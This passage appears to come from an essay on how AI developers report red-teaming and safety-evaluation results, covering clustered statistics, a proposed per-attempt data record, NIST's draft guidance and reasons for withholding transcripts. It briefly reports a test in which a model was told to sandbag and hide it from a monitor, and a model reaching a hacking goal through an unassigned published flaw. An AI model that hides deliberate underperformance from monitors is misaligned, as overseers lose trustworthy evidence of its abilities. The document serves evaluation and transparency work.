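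Dependence between observations is still a problem, though. In one test of Astra, OpenAI researchers told the model to underperform on purpose and hide it, then checked whether a monitor detected this. They used three responses to each of 400 questions and calculated Wilson intervals, which assume independent observations. If they counted every response separately, and responses to the same question always agreed, the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide.

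Kaur's worked example comes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, published in July 2023. On four of 328 held-out prompts (1.2%, 95% interval 0.33–3.09%), the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful.

Some arithmetic shows how much this leaves open. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between four and 20 harmful responses:

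4 / 1,640 = 0.24%, and 20 / 1,640 = 1.22%.

If flagging a prompt took a majority of its five responses, each of the other 324 prompts could have produced two harmful responses without being flagged. The rate per response could then be as high as

(4 × 5 + 324 × 2) / 1,640 = 40.7%.

The published count doesn't rule out a rate near 41%, though such a rate is extremely implausible. The only other evidence is a remark that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses.

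Kaur argues that claims about deployment should use the rate per response, because users receive responses, not prompts. This holds for ordinary use but not for claims about persistent attackers.

### A minimum record

Anthropic could have answered these questions by publishing a spreadsheet of 1,640 rows, each with a code for the prompt, a response number from one to five, and a verdict. Any red team can keep a similar record, with one row per attempt and a few more codes.

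| Field in each row | Analysis it permits |
|---|---|
| Request | A rate for each request, clustered standard errors, and paired comparisons between systems |
| Wording | Separating the effect of wording from the effect of the request, and finding duplicates |
| Attempt | At-least-once rates for any number of attempts up to the number made |
| Tester | An estimate of how much testers differ, and a check on whether a few account for most successes |
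| Judge and verdict | Agreement between judges and, with some human labels, a correction for their errors |
| Configuration | Separate rates by model version, language, tools and safeguards |

Adaptive testing also needs a code for the campaign, or somebody will count a hundred linked messages as a hundred trials.

The rest belongs in the report that accompanies the rows. The report should give the unit for every count, such as prompts, responses or campaigns. It should include the testers' full instructions, since instructions can change the success rate and another team can't repeat the exercise without them. It should also name the population of requests and users that the rate is meant to describe, so that readers know how far they can generalise and can reweight the results for a different population.

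Finally, the developer should give results for every group its claim covers. OpenAI comes close to this when it claims that Astra protects users under 18 better than Sol did and gives both models' scores in six categories of harm. A developer that calls its model safe "in all languages" should report the number of failures and attempts in each language it tested, and list the languages it didn't test.

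Kaur's template has 22 fields, which a developer would fill in once for each model and harm category after a test with no failures. Many of the fields are for results rather than raw data, such as an upper bound that allows for clustering, the smallest difference the test could detect, and the strongest claim the design supports. The template would work well alongside the rows of raw data, because filling it in commits the developer to a claim that other people can check against the rows.

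However, the template has no field for the judge, even though Kaur argues in the same paper that the scoring rule determines the harm rate. It includes a field for the correlation within clusters, which testers can estimate from the test or give as an upper limit, but they can give only an upper limit if the test found no failures.

Kaur also says that laboratories already have all the information the template requires. That is hard to believe for two fields, the testing procedure's success rate against a model known to be unsafe and its success rate against an acceptable model. Kaur concedes that almost no laboratory reports the first rate and that the second is even harder to estimate.

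In its draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, NIST suggests that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, which would come closer to the row-by-row record. The proposed practices are voluntary, and the document was an initial public draft when Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) appeared on 31 March. NIST's draft deals mainly with automated tests of ability, although NIST says that many of the practices also apply to robustness. Such tests have no human testers, so a red team would have to add its own tester codes and instructions.

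NIST treats the number of trials per item as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repetition a basic requirement, with the variation for each task published. In their own study of 14 models, they ran each task five times, which is enough to reveal tasks with mixed results but not to measure small probabilities of failure.

NIST also describes publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. Readers can use transcripts to judge the same responses by another criterion, which they can't do with coded verdicts. When the Princeton researchers checked transcripts from a test of customer-service agents, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

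### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers also have more reason to withhold transcripts than other results, because a working jailbreak or a usable answer to a dangerous request could help an attacker. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its safeguards report, partly for this reason. But the risk comes from the text of the transcripts, and a row that reads "request 17, wording 3, attempt 5, success" would not help an attacker.

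Rates by category are riskier to publish, because attackers can use a high rate in a named category to decide where to look. A developer can wait until it has fixed the weakness, or publish the highest rate and its count without naming the category. It can also show outsiders the sensitive material in private. OpenAI showed selected third parties its detailed scenarios for biological misuse. Auditors with similar access to transcripts could confirm that the coded rows match the transcripts.

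Testers have a claim to privacy, particularly if they spent weeks writing hate speech or drawing on their own experience of it. Replacing names with codes usually protects them, and Anthropic's public data from its 2022 crowd exercise uses worker numbers this way. In a small exercise, a code combined with someone's ethnicity and profession may be enough to identify them. The red team can then publish the number of testers and the spread of their success rates, and share individual testers' data only with auditors. If there are only two testers, even publishing the spread reveals too much, because each could work out the other's result.

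Developers keep some details secret so that rivals don't learn how their filters work, and testing firms do so because they make a living from their attack methods. Both can protect this information and still disclose how many campaigns took place, how long they lasted and how they ended. A report can label a configuration "C2, filters on" without describing the filters. Avoiding embarrassment is also a commercial reason for secrecy, but readers most need the results that a developer would rather not publish.

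Developers can also publish redacted documents. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report. A redacted document is much more convincing if the developer describes the kind of material it removed and somebody independent has read the full version.

The last reason is contamination. If a test becomes public, later models may learn the answers during training. OpenAI describes a similar problem in one of Astra's hacking tests. The model failed to exploit the software flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

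A developer can publish coded results while keeping the test itself secret. The codes have to stay the same from one model to the next so that readers can make paired comparisons. When the developer retires the test, it can release the requests, unless they are dangerous in themselves. OpenAI has already dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models do so well on them, and releasing those requests would be an easy place to start. Kaur would go further and have independent bodies hold the tests under controlled access.

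Readers can't tell from coded results whether the requests were valid tests. Chouldechova and colleagues could criticize the "political" requests only because they could read them. When a developer withholds its requests, someone outside the company needs to read at least a random sample and publish how many ask for something the stated policy forbids.
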